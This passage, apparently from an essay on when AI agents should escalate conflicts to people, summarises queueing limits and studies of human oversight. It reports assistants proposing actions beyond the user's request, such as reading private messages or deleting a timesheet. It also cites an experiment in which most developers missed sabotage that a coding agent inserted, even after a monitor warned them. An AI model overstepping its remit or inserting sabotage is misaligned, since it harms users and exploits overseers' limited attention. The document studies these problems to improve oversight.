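Even a low escalation rate can produce a lot of work. If OpenKedge escalated 0.1% of changes at its peak of 3,200 a second, people would receive 11,520 cases an hour. At two minutes per case, the system would need 384 reviewers working without a break.

Few organisations will have anything like that load. A small company whose agents make 2,000 changes a day could escalate 1% of them and give someone about 40 minutes of work. But the time people wait for an answer also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory:

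average wait = chance of having to wait / (cases the reviewers can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With a single reviewer, the chance that a case has to wait equals the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour, assuming that cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and all stay in the queue until they are reviewed.

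| Cases per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 55% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 82% |

Besanson considers escalation ineffective if the average wait is longer than the deadline. With a ten-minute deadline, a load of 24 cases an hour would pass this test even though 29% of them would miss the deadline. A better test is the share of cases that miss the deadline. The 384 reviewers would fail either test because they would have no spare capacity, so the queue would keep growing.

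The queue also affects the threshold for escalating. Deferring to a person has a greater downside when the wait is long, so a conflict worth escalating on a quiet morning may not be worth escalating when 50 others are waiting. Besanson therefore argues that designers should set the threshold and the number of reviewers together. They can also reduce the reviewers' load by telling agents the rules in advance, so that agents propose fewer actions that need review.

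### How well people judge agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the last, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The agent had searched the web, and half of its answers were wrong. Each participant judged some answers with an ordinary display of the agent's steps and others with a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

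| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but were more confident in doing so with the new one. Some justified their decisions by saying the agent's plan seemed reasonable. The new display also put green check marks beside requirements the agent believed it had met, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these added to the false confidence.

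The participants could search the web themselves and took nearly four minutes per judgement, so reviewers with less time might do worse. At the participants' pace, the 11,520 cases an hour would need about 745 reviewers instead of 384. Choosing between two opening hours should be easier than checking web research, but deciding whether two code changes are compatible might be harder.

People decide much faster when an agent asks them for permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some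 actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Rules set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

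The first group spent less than eight seconds per action. In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so their rules settled little in advance. Yan found that participants had explicitly approved most of the excess actions that went through in this group. The gap between this group and the one that approved every action is statistically reliable, but the gap with the second group is not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

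The approvals aren't all mistakes. Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to call the airport, even though nobody had asked it to. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Still, between 35% and 59% of those asked approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which suggests that a confirmation prompt alone is weak protection against an irreversible action.

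Professional developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't. This last difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

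Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without a close look. An arbiter could similarly show a reviewer both proposals beside the current state, along with what each actor had read and when. That seems more useful than an agent's own summary of why its change is right.

Designers should also be careful about what a system learns from approvals. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. If an arbiter counts every approval as a success, a tired reviewer's approvals can raise an agent's trust score, and the agent then faces fewer checks.

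### Supervising several agents at once

A reviewer often has other work to do. Wu and colleagues cite older research on automation, which found that people monitor a machine less closely when busy with other tasks and pay less attention to a warning each time it recurs. Automation can also replace a task with the demanding job of watching a machine do it. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

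In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stopped and needed an answer. Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps plan the work, records what each agent does and shows which agents are waiting. Sixteen developers completed short sets of tasks with and without it.

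With the tool, developers finished 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. Fourteen developers finished all six tasks, up from eight. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool helped them find the agent that needed attention, which would also help with escalations, but judging that agent's work apparently remained just as hard.

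Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

People can still catch errors that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who found the errors when a person worked with a team of agents on three experiments. Excluding errors caught by whoever made them, the person accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the lead agent for 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer seems most useful when they know something the agents don't, as a shop owner does when they can see the door.

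### Which conflicts need a person

The case for a human decision is strongest when the principals want different things, as the two shop owners do. The accuracy figures from these studies matter less here because the owners are deciding what they want instead of checking an agent's answer. But this is a reason to ask the owners themselves, since leaving the decision to a hired reviewer who has never met them is no more justified than following a written rule.

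Irreversible actions also justify escalation, because letting the wrong action win does so much harm that even a small chance of error exceeds the threshold. But the studies suggest that one quick approval isn't enough. Reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test accepted 46% of wrong proposals. Requiring a second reviewer's approval would reduce that to about 21% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they would probably overlook some of the same things, so the real figure would be higher. A waiting period before the action takes effect would give other people a chance to object.

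Routine escalation is much harder to justify. Every unnecessary case lengthens the queue and may take attention away from a serious one. Routine escalation can also make a system look safer than it is, because the log shows a human approval beside each action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Rereading the data or checking a sensor can settle many conflicts, so the arbiter should call a person only if the result is doubtful.

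### When no person has authority over both sides

In the dispute over holiday hours, neither company's manager can overrule the other's. MPAC can enforce an arbiter's decision only if the companies have agreed on an arbiter. If they set no role policy, the coordinator makes everyone a contributor, and contributors can't resolve conflicts. If both companies are owners instead, each can apparently decide the dispute in its own favour before the other escalates it, so they would need a further rule.

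Companies that share a coordinator also have to trust whoever runs it. Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator may crash but won't cheat. A company that hosts the coordinator for its rival could delay messages or favour its own agents, so a neutral host or a log that both companies can check would be safer.

The rule for what the page shows until the managers agree affects the negotiation. If the old hours stay up, the delivery company has no reason to negotiate with the shopping centre. A temporary notice such as "holiday hours unconfirmed" gives both companies a reason to settle, though the one that loses less business from the notice can hold out longer. The page could also show both versions and name the source of each, which is honest but leaves customers to work out whose hours are right.

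Some disputes arise after the agents have acted. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for contesting transactions between agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the organisation that develops internet standards. Stone starts from the premise that cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that the transaction satisfied the contract. Similarly, a signed log of the shop's page can prove which agent changed the hours, but not whether that agent's company had the right to set them.

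For the holiday hours, the two companies could name the shop's owner as arbiter, since the owner decides when the shop opens. Two companies whose agents draw on a shared budget may have no obvious arbiter. They would need to agree on one, or on a formula, before the agents start spending, while neither company knows which side of a dispute it will be on.
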